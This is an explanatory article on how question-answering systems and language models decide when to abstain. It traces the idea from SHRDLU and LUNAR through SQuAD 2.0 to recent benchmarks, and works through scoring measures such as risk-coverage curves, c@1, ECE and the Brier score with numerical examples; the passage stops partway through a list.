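# Calibration and abstention in question answering, and how they led to studies of whether language models know what they know

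## What it means for a question-answering system to know when not to answer

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing that builds programs to answer questions in ordinary language. Some search a database, some read a passage of text, and some rely on what a language model retained from its training. All of them make mistakes, and a wrong answer usually looks like a right one. Researchers have therefore long built systems that can abstain, or decline to answer, when an error is likely.

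To abstain sensibly, a system needs some signal of how likely it is to be wrong. "Knowing when not to answer" means having such a signal and acting on it, and does not imply any insight on the system's part. The signal may be a failed grammatical analysis, a probability, or the output of a second program that judges the first. In 2022 alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend, began to ask whether large language models know what they know. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state its uncertainty in words, and Kadavath and colleagues had models judge their own answers. Question-answering researchers had already studied much of what they measured.

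### Task formats and scores

In extractive question answering, a system called a reader model receives a question and a passage, and must answer by selecting a stretch of the passage, called a span. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) treats every span as a candidate answer, and the reader distributes probability over all of them. A 100-word passage has 5,050 spans, so a typical neural reader gives each word one score as a possible start of the answer and another as a possible end. It then scores each span by adding the first word's start score to the last word's end score.

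These scores can be any number, positive or negative. To turn them into probabilities, the model raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, an operation called the softmax. Suppose the passage reads "The museum opened in 1902 and moved to its present building in 1934", and the question is when the museum opened. For simplicity, suppose the model scores only three spans: "1902" with a score of 3, "1934" with 1, and "its present building" with 0. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%.

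Subtracting ten from all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. So if every candidate fits the question badly, the one that fits slightly better than the rest can still receive a high probability. The probabilities must also add up to one over the candidates, whether or not the right answer is among them, and much of the later trouble with abstention comes from these two properties.

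For multiple-choice questions, the model likewise scores each option and applies the softmax to the scores, but the list is much shorter. With four options, the top probability cannot fall below 25%, so 30% is close to the minimum, whereas it is far above the minimum for a span chosen from thousands.

Open-ended questions come with no passage to select from and no list of options. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns each token a probability given those before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. But one fact can be worded in many ways. "Washington", "George Washington" and "It was Washington" divide the probability among them, so each may have a low probability even when their total is high. A question may also have several correct answers with different meanings. Wermter and Lehnert (1990), in *A Survey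 of Question Answering in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of "Where is Tom?", to which both "in New York" and "in graduate school" can be right, depending on the context.

### Three reasons to abstain

The museum passage names no designer, so even a careful human reader could not use it to answer "Who designed the present building?" A question is unanswerable in this sense when nobody could answer it from the information given. An extractive reader that cannot abstain will still return a span, perhaps "The museum".

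The passage does answer "When did the museum leave its first home?", since it gives 1934 as the year of the move. But a weak model may connect "first" with the opening and return "1902", so it should abstain even though a better model should answer. In Kamath and colleagues' account of selective prediction, a model should abstain when its best guess would be wrong, which depends on the model as much as on the question.

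A third reason for caution is that the input may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, developers might train a reader on encyclopedia paragraphs and questions that people wrote while looking at them. A user might then give it a few web search snippets and a clue in the style of a television quiz, such as "It packed up its collection and changed address in 1934." Such an input is out-of-domain, meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data.

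A system should decide whether to abstain by how likely its answer is to be wrong, and an unfamiliar input is only one piece of evidence about that. Kamath and colleagues reject abstaining on every input that a detector flags as unusual. They consider that policy too conservative, because readers often get a fair share of out-of-domain questions right. The three reasons also call for different fixes. Fetching another passage may help with the missing designer but does nothing for a reader that confuses two dates.

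Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) give a more recent and different classification in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in large language models. They propose that a chatbot should weigh three scores: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well query and response agree with human values. The system abstains if any score falls below its own threshold. The first category covers more than cases like the missing designer, since it also includes ambiguous questions and sources that contradict each other. Unfamiliar input has no threshold of its own. The values score applies to general-purpose assistants, which may refuse a dangerous request they could have answered correctly. This is a separate subject from error, which was the concern of the question-answering research that led up to the 2022 studies.

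### Selective prediction and calibration

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence is high enough. Kamath and colleagues trace the idea in machine learning as far back as work by Chow in 1957. The system produces an answer and a confidence score, and the person who runs the system chooses a threshold. The system shows the user the answer if the score is at or above the threshold and abstains otherwise. The simplest confidence score is the probability the model gives to its top answer, a baseline researchers call MaxProb.

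Choosing a threshold means trading coverage, the share of questions a system answers, against risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose that with a strict threshold a system answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 6 of them wrong. Its coverage is 60% and its risk is 10%. With a looser threshold it might answer 80 and get 16 wrong, which raises coverage to 80% and risk to 20%. No threshold is right for every use, because a wrong answer can do more harm in a pharmacy than in a trivia game.

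Calibration differs from selective prediction, though the two are easily confused. A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Selective prediction is less demanding than calibration in one way and more demanding in another, as two imaginary systems show.

One system assigns 90% confidence to every right answer it gives and 80% to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, since its answers at 80% are never right, yet a threshold of 85% separates right from wrong perfectly. A second system is right on 70% of questions and assigns 70% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but its confidence is useless for abstaining because any threshold will either accept or reject every answer. Kamath and colleagues explain that selective prediction generally depends only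 on relative confidence, meaning whether right answers rank above wrong ones, whereas calibration depends on the absolute numbers.

Still, calibration affects abstention in practice. A model may be well calibrated on familiar questions but far too confident on unfamiliar ones. When it receives a mix of both, wrong answers to unfamiliar questions at 90% confidence rank above right answers to familiar questions at 80%. This uneven miscalibration harms abstention more than a uniform bias does, because changing the threshold can compensate for a uniform bias.

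### How earlier systems declined

The first systems had no probabilities, and they abstained when a specific processing step failed. The best-documented case is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. Users typed commands and questions to it in English, and it controlled a simulated robot hand over a table of toy blocks and pyramids. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) lists its stock replies: "I DON'T UNDERSTAND" when it could not analyze a sentence and "I CAN'T" when it could not execute a command. If a user typed an unfamiliar word, such as "steeple", the program interrupted at once to report it.

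SHRDLU used a more elaborate procedure for references to objects. For a phrase such as "the pyramid", it collected every object in the scene that fitted the description. If it found too many, it kept only those mentioned in the current or preceding sentence, then went back one sentence at a time until it had the right number or too many. At the start of Winograd's sample dialogue, the scene has three pyramids and none has been mentioned, so the command to grasp "the pyramid" fails and the program prints that it does not understand which one the user means. A few lines later, after an answer has listed the blue pyramid among the contents of the box, SHRDLU can resolve the same phrase.

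One exchange with SHRDLU comes closer to the modern problem. Asked whether a block can support a pyramid, the program searched the scene, found a case and printed "YES". Asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it found no case and printed "I DON'T KNOW". Winograd explains that the question makes sense, but the program had no easy way to tell because the scene contained no example. When the user claimed that five blocks had stood to the left of the box, however, the program contradicted him and listed four. Winograd had given it complete information about where things were, so a failed search was good evidence for "no". Its information about what can support what was not complete. Whether the program answered "no" or "I don't know" therefore depended on what the programmer had declared its data to cover.

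Replies of this kind are useful because one can trace each of them to the step that failed, but they don't express degrees of confidence. Once a sentence had passed every step, SHRDLU printed its answer without qualification, and the closest thing to a hedge was a note on how it had interpreted a pronoun. This worked because the program's whole world was a table of blocks, which left little room for a confident mistake.

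Outside such a world, systems had visible gaps. LUNAR, a system of the early 1970s, translated geologists' questions into queries to a database of 13,000 entries on moon rock samples. Wermter and Lehnert report that in informal tests in 1971, it could process about 78% of the queries. Another 12% failed because of problems that simple changes to the system could fix, and 10% failed because of deeper flaws in its grammar or semantics. The 78% resembles a coverage figure, but it resulted from the system's limits rather than a chosen threshold.

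Later in the 1970s, Wendy Lehnert built QUALM, which answered questions about short stories. Her book *The Process of Question Answering* (1978) starts from the premise that a theory of how people answer questions must include a theory of how their memory is organized. QUALM so relied on scripts, structures that encode what normally happens in a restaurant or on a subway. In one example that Wermter and Lehnert reproduce, QUALM is asked whether anything unusual happened on the subway and answers that a thief picked John's pocket. It could answer this because the subway script specified what was usual.

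The scripts also limited what QUALM could answer. It could handle questions about why something had not happened only if a script had created the expectation that it would. A restaurant script includes paying the bill, so the program had a starting point for answering "Why didn't John pay?" but none for "Why didn't John telephone his sister?" As with SHRDLU, a person had written the structures that set these limits and could inspect them.

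Later systems had to search large collections of text, where a step seldom fails outright and the search nearly always returns at least a poor candidate answer. These systems were built as pipelines. One component analyzed the question, others found documents and proposed answers, and often a separate answer validator judged whether a proposed answer was correct. Kamath and colleagues note that these validators often relied on external knowledge about entities. For example, a validator could reject a candidate answer to a "who" question because its reference source listed the name as a city.

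Abstention also became part of shared tasks, competitions in which many teams run their systems on the same questions. ResPubliQA, which used questions about European legislation, and QA4MRE, a series of multiple-choice reading tests, both let systems leave questions blank. Under their measure, c@1, a blank could earn some credit but a wrong answer earned none, so teams benefited from finding out where their systems were weak.

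IBM's Watson, which played the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, faced the same choice under time pressure, since a contestant who buzzes in and answers wrongly loses money. Watson generated many candidate answers, gathered evidence for and against each, and combined the evidence into a confidence score, which it used to decide whether to buzz. This was selective prediction, though not under that name, and it relied on a graded measure of confidence, which SHRDLU's replies lacked.

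### From pipelines to neural readers

From about 2015 neural readers began to replace these pipelines, and by 2018 they dominated research on answering questions from a passage. Such a reader is a single network that takes in the question and the passage and outputs probabilities over spans of the passage. Developers train it end to end, adjusting all of its parameters together to favour the right span. These readers did impressively well on new questions from the same dataset as their training data, but tended to do poorly on questions from elsewhere.

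Systems eventually dropped the separate validation step, which left only the reader's own probability for deciding whether to answer. The usual training data did little to prepare the reader for this decision. In the first version of SQuAD, a widely used collection of questions on Wikipedia passages, every question has an answer in its passage. A reader trained only on such data never sees a case where it should select nothing.

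Researchers then gradually began to give systems the missing judgment about when not to answer. In 2018, the second version of SQuAD added questions that the passage does not answer. The same year, Dong and colleagues trained a second model to estimate whether a program that translates sentences into formal queries was right. Rodriguez and colleagues did the same for a quiz game in 2019. Both groups trained and tested on the same kind of data. Kamath and colleagues then studied systems whose users also ask questions that the developers did not foresee.

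## How to score a system that may decline to answer

Question answering systems are usually scored by accuracy, the share of all questions they get right. Accuracy counts an unanswered question as wrong, so a system can never gain by abstaining. To compare systems that abstain, researchers have penalized wrong answers more than abstentions, plotted errors against the number of questions answered, or scored the systems' confidence values directly.

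### From the price of an error to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average from the chance of being right and loses c(1 − p) from the chance of being wrong. Answering is better than silence when

p − c(1 − p) > 0.

Multiplying out gives p + cp > c, and dividing by 1 + c gives

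p > c/(1 + c).

A penalty of 1 therefore puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 4 at 80%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the system should never abstain, since even a wild guess may earn a point and a wrong answer loses none.

The rule goes back to Chow, who worked with costs rather than points. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes his 1970 model, in which wrong predictions and abstentions each have a cost, and the best policy is to abstain whenever the expected cost of predicting exceeds the cost of abstaining. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.2, the system should abstain when its chance of error is above 20%. A penalty of 4 points gives the same policy, and in general a penalty of c corresponds to an abstention cost of 1/(1 + c).

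Researchers now apply the rule to language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that the instructions for each question state a confidence threshold t and the matching penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t). (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) India's JEE and some other national examinations also penalize wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT.

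What a score measures depends on whether the system is told the penalty. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, graded commercial products that answer from a collection of documents with a penalty of 4, but applied it only afterwards, so they measured how readily each product abstains as shipped. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) put the penalty into the prompt, which tests whether a model adjusts to it. If the penalty is unstated, a system can be tuned to only one guess at it, and the system that scores best at a penalty of 1 may not score best at 9.

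The derivation also assumes that p is the true probability of being right, but a real system has only an estimate. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to a set of answers, but only 70% of them are right. At a penalty of 4, a model following the rule would give all of these answers and lose an average of half a point per question (0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5). *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on pattern recognition, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of object and reports an advantage on remote-sensing images.

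Often nobody can say what value c should have. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how many needless handovers are as bad as one mistake. A developer can instead fix the highest acceptable risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both formulations lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's. The system answers when the chance of error is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and may have to choose at random when it is exactly at the threshold. The formulations differ only in how they set the threshold.

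### Risk and coverage at every threshold

A system's risk at one threshold is a poor guide to its risk at another. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied the whole trade-off between risk and coverage in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Researchers now plot it as a risk-coverage curve, which shows the risk at every level of coverage. They sort the answers from most to least confident, then lower the threshold one answer at a time. Here is the curve for a five-question test on which a system's answers, from most to least confident, were right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

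| Answers given | Last answer added | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Risk usually rises with coverage, but it can dip, as it does here at the fourth answer.

The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. On a small test, it is the average of the risks in the last column, here about 0.20. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the expected risk if someone picks the coverage at random. If the system had ranked both wrong answers last, the area would have been 0.13, the minimum for a system that gets three of five questions right. The area therefore depends on both how many answers are right and how well confidence sorts them.

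Coverage at a fixed accuracy is the largest share of questions the system can answer while maintaining that accuracy. It suits a user who already knows how many errors they can tolerate. In the example, coverage is 80% if three in four answers must be right, and 40% if all must be. Kamath and colleagues report the area together with coverage at 80% and 90% accuracy.

Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to choose a confidence threshold that is likely to keep the risk on new data within a target. Their procedure sorts a set of labelled examples by confidence and searches for the threshold that lets the system answer as many as possible within the target risk. For each candidate threshold, it computes an upper bound on the true risk, to allow for luck in the sample. They tried it on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and gets about 6.5% wrong when it has to classify everything.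 With a target risk of 1%, the network classified 78.6% of a fresh set of images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The bound is meant to hold with probability 99.9%, but only if the new examples come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, which out-of-domain questions do not.

The five-question example shows a flaw in the area under the curve. A mistake in first place counts towards the risk at every level of coverage, so it adds 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28, to the sum of the five risks. A mistake in last place adds only 1/5, less than a tenth as much. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that this gives far too much weight to the most confident errors. They divide the number of wrong answers the system gives by the total number of questions, rather than by the number it answers. A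 mistake then adds 1 in first place and 1/5 less in each later place, so a mistake in last place still adds 1/5. The change substantially altered their ranking of 13 ways of computing confidence on five of six datasets.

Question-answering researchers had faced the same problem much earlier. At TREC 2002, one of a series of shared evaluations, teams ranked their answers by confidence, and the organizers computed the accuracy of the answers up to each position in the list, then averaged those values. That score equals one minus the area computed above. In *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) objected to it because questions at the top of the list count much more than the rest.

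### c@1, a single score for a test with blanks

Peñas and Rodrigo wanted one number for reading tests in which every question has exactly one correct option, so that a blank is neither right nor wrong. They began with the scheme of +1 for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −1 for a wrong answer. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it equals the share of right answers plus half the share of blanks. Every system therefore gets half a point per blank, however well or badly it does on the questions it answers, and they considered this arbitrary. In their own measure, c@1, a blank earns the system's accuracy over the whole test:

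c@1 = (right + blank × right/all) / all

A system that gets 5 of 10 questions right and 2 wrong, and leaves 3 blank, has a c@1 of (5 + 3 × 0.5)/10 = 0.65. If it had answered those three and got them wrong, it would have scored 0.50. In a 2009 shared task with 500 questions, one system got 237 right and 156 wrong and left 107 blank, while another got 236 right and 264 wrong. Both have an accuracy of 0.47, but c@1 is 0.58 for the first and 0.47 for the second.

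Peñas and Rodrigo considered instead giving each unanswered question credit equal to the system's accuracy on the questions it answered. They rejected this because a system could get a perfect score by answering only the one question it was sure of. Under c@1, a system that did this on a ten-question test would score 0.19.

Although c@1 has no explicit penalty for wrong answers, it implies a threshold for when to answer. For a system with r right answers and b blanks among n questions, filling in one more blank raises the expected score if the chance of being right exceeds r/(n + b − 1). With 5 right and 3 blank out of 10, that threshold is 5/12, or about 42%. With only 2 right and 3 blank, it falls to about 17%, so a random guess among four options, which has a 25% chance of being right, raises the expected score. Weaker systems therefore gain more from guessing, whereas under a fixed penalty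 the threshold is the same for every system.

### Scoring the confidence numbers

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a system's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Each pair of one right and one wrong answer scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, one half if the two are equal and 0 otherwise, and AUROC is the average score over all pairs. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence threshold falls.

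Because AUROC does not depend on how many answers are right, it can mislead when systems differ in accuracy. A system that gets 5 of 10 questions right and is most confident in those five has an AUROC of 1. Another that gets 9 of 10 right but is most confident in its single mistake has an AUROC of 0. Yet if each answers only the eight questions it is most confident about, the first gets three wrong and the second gets one wrong. Comparing systems of equal accuracy solves only part of the problem. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, at equal accuracy, one system is at least as good as another everywhere on the receiver operating characteristic plot exactly when it is at least as good everywhere on the risk-coverage plot. But if the two systems' curves cross, the one with the higher AUROC can still make more errors at some levels of coverage.

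Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and how often answers at that confidence are right. On a finite test few answers share exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins, often ten bins of ten percentage points each. Expected calibration error (ECE) is then

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

The Brier score needs no bins. It scores each answer separately and averages the results:

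Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 10 questions and each gets 6 right. A reports 60% confidence in every answer, while B reports 99% confidence in its right answers and 95% in its wrong ones.

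All of A's answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its ECE is 0. Each right answer has a squared error of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each wrong one has 0.6² = 0.36, so the average, A's Brier score, is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, all ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. A answers all ten questions at a threshold of 60% or lower and none at a higher one, so no threshold brings its risk below 40%.

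B's answers also all fall in one bin, from 90% to 100%. Their average confidence is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.974 and their accuracy is 0.6, so B's ECE is 0.374. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.95², or 0.361. Yet in all 24 pairs the right answer has the higher confidence, so the AUROC is 1. With a threshold of 97%, B answers 60% of the questions and makes no errors.

| | System A | System B |
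|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.374 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.361 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coverage without error | 0% | 60% |

So calibration and usefulness for abstention are separate properties, and each of these systems has only one of them.

B also does better on the area under the risk-coverage curve, at about 0.11 against 0.40 for A, provided that the software treats ties properly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that an existing program added answers with equal confidence one at a time. For A, this means adding them in the order of the test file. A's area is 0.11, the same as B's, if the file lists the six right answers first, and 0.74 if it lists the four wrong ones first. Adding tied answers in a single step stops their order from affecting the area.

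Whether a system needs calibrated probabilities or only a good ranking depends on how the developer sets the threshold. The earlier penalty of 4 per wrong answer gives a threshold of 80%. If both systems apply it to their own confidence, A abstains on every question and scores 0. B answers every question, because both of its confidence levels are above 80%, and scores 6 − 4 × 4 = −10. So a developer who computes the threshold from the penalty needs calibrated probabilities. Ranking is enough if the developer can search for the best threshold using labelled questions of the same kind. With a threshold of 97%, B scores 6, while A cannot score above 0 at any threshold.

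A developer can also use labelled questions to repair B's calibration. If B's answers at 99% confidence are always right and its answers at 95% are always wrong, the developer can change those confidences to 100% and 0%. Relabelling doesn't help A, because A gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence. In this sense poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, though the repair holds only as long as new questions resemble the labelled ones.

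Calibration also matters when a person uses the predicted probability to make a decision. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. A system judged only on its errors should predict that the patient will not develop cancer, since that is probably right. But a doctor who knows that the risk is 30% might plan the patient's care quite differently.

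### Weaknesses of ECE and what a proper scoring rule avoids

ECE depends on the bin boundaries. B's ECE of 0.374 came from putting 95% and 99% into the same bin. If narrower bins separate them, the gaps are 1 point for the right answers and 95 points for the wrong ones, and ECE becomes 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.386. The shared bin gives a lower value because B's 1-point underconfidence on its right answers offsets a little of its overconfidence on the wrong ones.

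The difference can be much greater when large errors in opposite directions share a bin. For example, a system might give ten answers at 72% confidence, all correct, and ten at 78%, of which five are correct. In a bin from 70% to 80%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is 0. But the first group is 28 points underconfident and the second is 28 points overconfident. The ECE also doesn't reflect that the more confident answers are less accurate.

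Narrower bins would expose this case, where errors cancel within a wide bin, but they hold fewer answers, so chance can look like miscalibration. In the extreme, each bin contains a single answer, whose accuracy can only be 0% or 100%. If a perfectly calibrated system gives an answer 70% confidence, it then appears to be off by 30 points when the answer is right and 70 points when it is wrong, or 42 points on average.

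Some errors cancel at any bin width. A system might give every answer 60% confidence while getting 90% of history questions and 30% of chemistry questions right. If the test has equal numbers of both, the system's ECE is 0, although 60% is wrong for either subject. A developer could also bring any system's ECE to about 0 by replacing all its confidence scores with its overall accuracy, but this would erase any ranking of answers that the scores had provided.

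A proper scoring rule is one that gives the best expected score to a system that states the true probability. The Brier score is such a rule. If an answer has probability p of being right and the system states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, and the first reaches its minimum, zero, when q equals p. Squaring is essential here. If the score were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, a system with a 60% chance of being right would expect a penalty of 0.48 from stating 60% and 0.40 from stating 100%, so overstating its confidence would improve its expected score.

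The Brier score needs no bins. It scores each answer separately, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. It also improves when a system's confidence reflects differences in its accuracy between subjects. The system that attaches 60% to every history and chemistry answer has a Brier score of 0.24. If it instead attached its actual accuracy in each subject, 90% for history and 30% for chemistry, its score would fall to 0.15. Its ECE would be 0 in both cases.

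However, the Brier score can still mislead as a guide to abstention, and it puts A ahead of B. Traub and colleagues object that it assesses ranking and calibration together, when only ranking matters for deciding which answers to withhold. Grouping answers with the same confidence separates the two. The Brier score is then the sum of a calibration part, which is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy, and a remainder, which is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) over the groups. A's calibration part is 0, so its whole score of 0.24 is remainder, which changing the groups' confidence values cannot reduce. B's remainder is 0 because each group is either all right or all wrong, so correcting the confidence values would remove its entire score of 0.361.

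## Questions that have no answer

SQuAD 1.1, the first version of SQuAD, has only answerable questions, so a reader model can score well on it by picking the span that seems most related to the question, without checking that the passage supports that answer. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) tried to make that check necessary by adding 53,775 ordinary-looking questions that the passages do not answer. They called the combined dataset SQuAD 2.0.

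### Writing questions that a passage does not answer

A program can easily make unanswerable questions, for instance by pairing a question with a different paragraph of the same article. But such questions are easy to detect, because the new paragraph may have little to do with the question or may contain nothing of the type it asks for. If the question asks for a company and the paragraph names none, a reader can abstain without understanding either. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore wanted questions that were relevant to the paragraph, and paragraphs that contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type.

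Paid crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. For each paragraph of a Wikipedia article, a worker wrote up to five questions that could not be answered from the paragraph alone. Each question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible answer. The workers also saw the existing SQuAD questions about the paragraph, which encouraged them to write in the same style.

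One paragraph on American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph never names the treaty, but a reader who looks for the title of a law near "1937" will find the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the new questions. The worker had swapped a name, number or date in 21 and used an antonym in 20, while in another 24 the paragraph did not imply any answer. Seven turned out to be answerable, so even a perfect reader would lose a few points on this dataset.

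### Scoring "no answer" against the best span

The three readers that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested all learn to predict the probability that a question is unanswerable, alongside their probabilities for spans. One simple way to do this is to give "no answer" its own score and include it in the softmax. For example, the museum passage does not answer the question of who designed the museum's present building. If a reader scores "The museum" at 2, "1902" at 0 and "no answer" at 3 for this question, the softmax gives "no answer" a probability of about 71% and "The museum" about 26%.

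An ordinary softmax over spans gives the same probabilities when every span's score drops by ten, so it can't show that all the spans fit badly. Adding a "no answer" score fixes this. If that score stays at 3 while the scores of both spans drop by ten, almost all the probability moves to "no answer". The model still has to learn when to do this from unanswerable questions, which make up a third of the SQuAD 2.0 training set.

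At test time, the reader abstains if the probability it assigns to "no answer" is above a threshold. Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold for each reader on a separate development set. This worked slightly better than taking the most probable option, perhaps because nearly half of the test questions are unanswerable, compared with a third of the training questions.

SQuAD 2.0 scores systems by exact match, which requires the correct span word for word, and by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. On an unanswerable question, both give full credit for abstaining and none for any answer. The best system had an F1 of 66.3, 23.2 points below the human score of 89.5. It was closer to the 48.9 that a system would have scored by always abstaining. On SQuAD 1.1, the same design scored 85.8, only 5.4 points below humans, although that human score is probably too low because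 it measured one person rather than a majority vote.

The difficulty came largely from how the workers wrote the questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained and tested the models with machine-made unanswerable questions. The best F1 was 83.0 for questions moved to another paragraph and 89.6 for questions with swapped words, compared with 67.6 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. When models or humans answered one of the workers' unanswerable questions, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answer.

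### Why this is different from predicting errors

Kamath and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on SQuAD 2.0, tested whether a model's ability to detect unanswerable questions helps it predict its own mistakes, and vice versa.

"Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift" mainly tested a reader trained on SQuAD 1.1 on an equal mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset, all labelled as answerable. The system had to abstain where the reader would be wrong. Repeating the experiment with a reader trained on SQuAD 2.0, which adds tens of thousands of unanswerable questions, made almost no difference. One method of deciding when to abstain used a trained calibrator, a second model that predicts whether the reader is right. With it, the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, fell from 18.47% to 18.38%. With MaxProb, it rose from 20.54% to 20.81%.

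They also ran the test in the other direction, using confidence scores from MaxProb and the calibrator to class a SQuAD 2.0 question as unanswerable whenever the score fell below a threshold. Even with the threshold that gave the highest exact match, the calibrator scored 54.0 and MaxProb 53.1, compared with 48.9 for the majority baseline, which always abstains. The reader gets about 81% of ordinary SQuAD questions right, so it would have scored about 90 if it had abstained on exactly the unanswerable half.

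Both results follow from how familiar the two kinds of question are to the reader and whether they have answers. An unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 has familiar wording and a familiar kind of paragraph, which contains a span of the right type. A reader trained on SQuAD 1.1 can therefore be confident on such questions, but it gets all of them wrong because it always returns a span. The out-of-domain questions are unfamiliar, but the reader can often answer them. It got between 40% and 48% right on four of the five other datasets, and 18% on the fifth. When every question has an answer, a signal that the passage contains no answer is little help in predicting which ones the reader will get wrong.

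Detecting unanswerable questions and predicting a model's own errors are probably most distinct when people write questions to mislead the model. Kamath and colleagues also examined 100 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset with automatically retrieved passages, on which their system abstained even though its reading model had the correct answer. In about a quarter of these, the passage did not contain enough evidence for the answer, so low confidence was reasonable and the two tasks overlapped.

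Questions from real users are even messier. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) criticises earlier work for treating all unanswerable questions alike. Of the 100 search-engine queries it examines that a dataset had labelled unanswerable, 20 were not questions (one example is a singer's name followed by "tour"). *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) analyses 800 unanswerable questions in six languages. Some had answers on the web, but the search step had failed to retrieve the right article, so better search would help more than abstaining.

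### Questions that nobody can answer

Chatbots often receive questions without a passage, so "unanswerable" needs a definition that doesn't depend on one. A paragraph may omit the name of a 1937 treaty, for example, but anyone can look it up. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) therefore collected questions that remain unanswerable however much one searches. They started with 2,858 candidates from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators, working independently with access to search engines, all judged unanswerable.

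The unanswerable questions in the SelfAware dataset include ones on which scientists disagree ("Are we alone in the universe?"), questions of taste, speculation about the future, philosophical puzzles and mathematical problems with too many unknowns. The dataset also has 2,337 answerable questions, chosen for their similarity to the unanswerable ones. A program compares each of a model's responses with a list of sentences that express uncertainty, and counts the response as uncertain if it is similar enough to any of them.

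F1 has a different meaning here. It combines precision, the share of uncertain responses that were given to unanswerable questions, with recall, the share of unanswerable questions that received an uncertain response. GPT-4 scored 75.5% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.9% on a sample of the same size. A model that expressed uncertainty about everything would score about 47% on the full dataset.

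SelfAware measures whether a model recognizes questions that nobody can answer. Yin and colleagues call this ability self-knowledge, but the F1 score ignores whether the model's answers are right. GPT-4 answered only 42.6% of the answerable questions correctly. If it answers one of them wrongly and with full confidence, its F1 does not change, but if it admits that it does not know, its F1 falls because the question counts as answerable. Yin and colleagues reasoned that a model plausibly has the knowledge it needs because the answers are in Wikipedia, which is part of the models' training data, but GPT-4's accuracy makes that assumption doubtful. Because SelfAware tests whether a model recognizes unanswerable questions, it resembles SQuAD 2.0 more than selective prediction in this respect.

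### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, brought many such tests together. They reviewed 82 datasets, kept 17, and made three more by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. The resulting 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions, cover six situations:

- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false premise;
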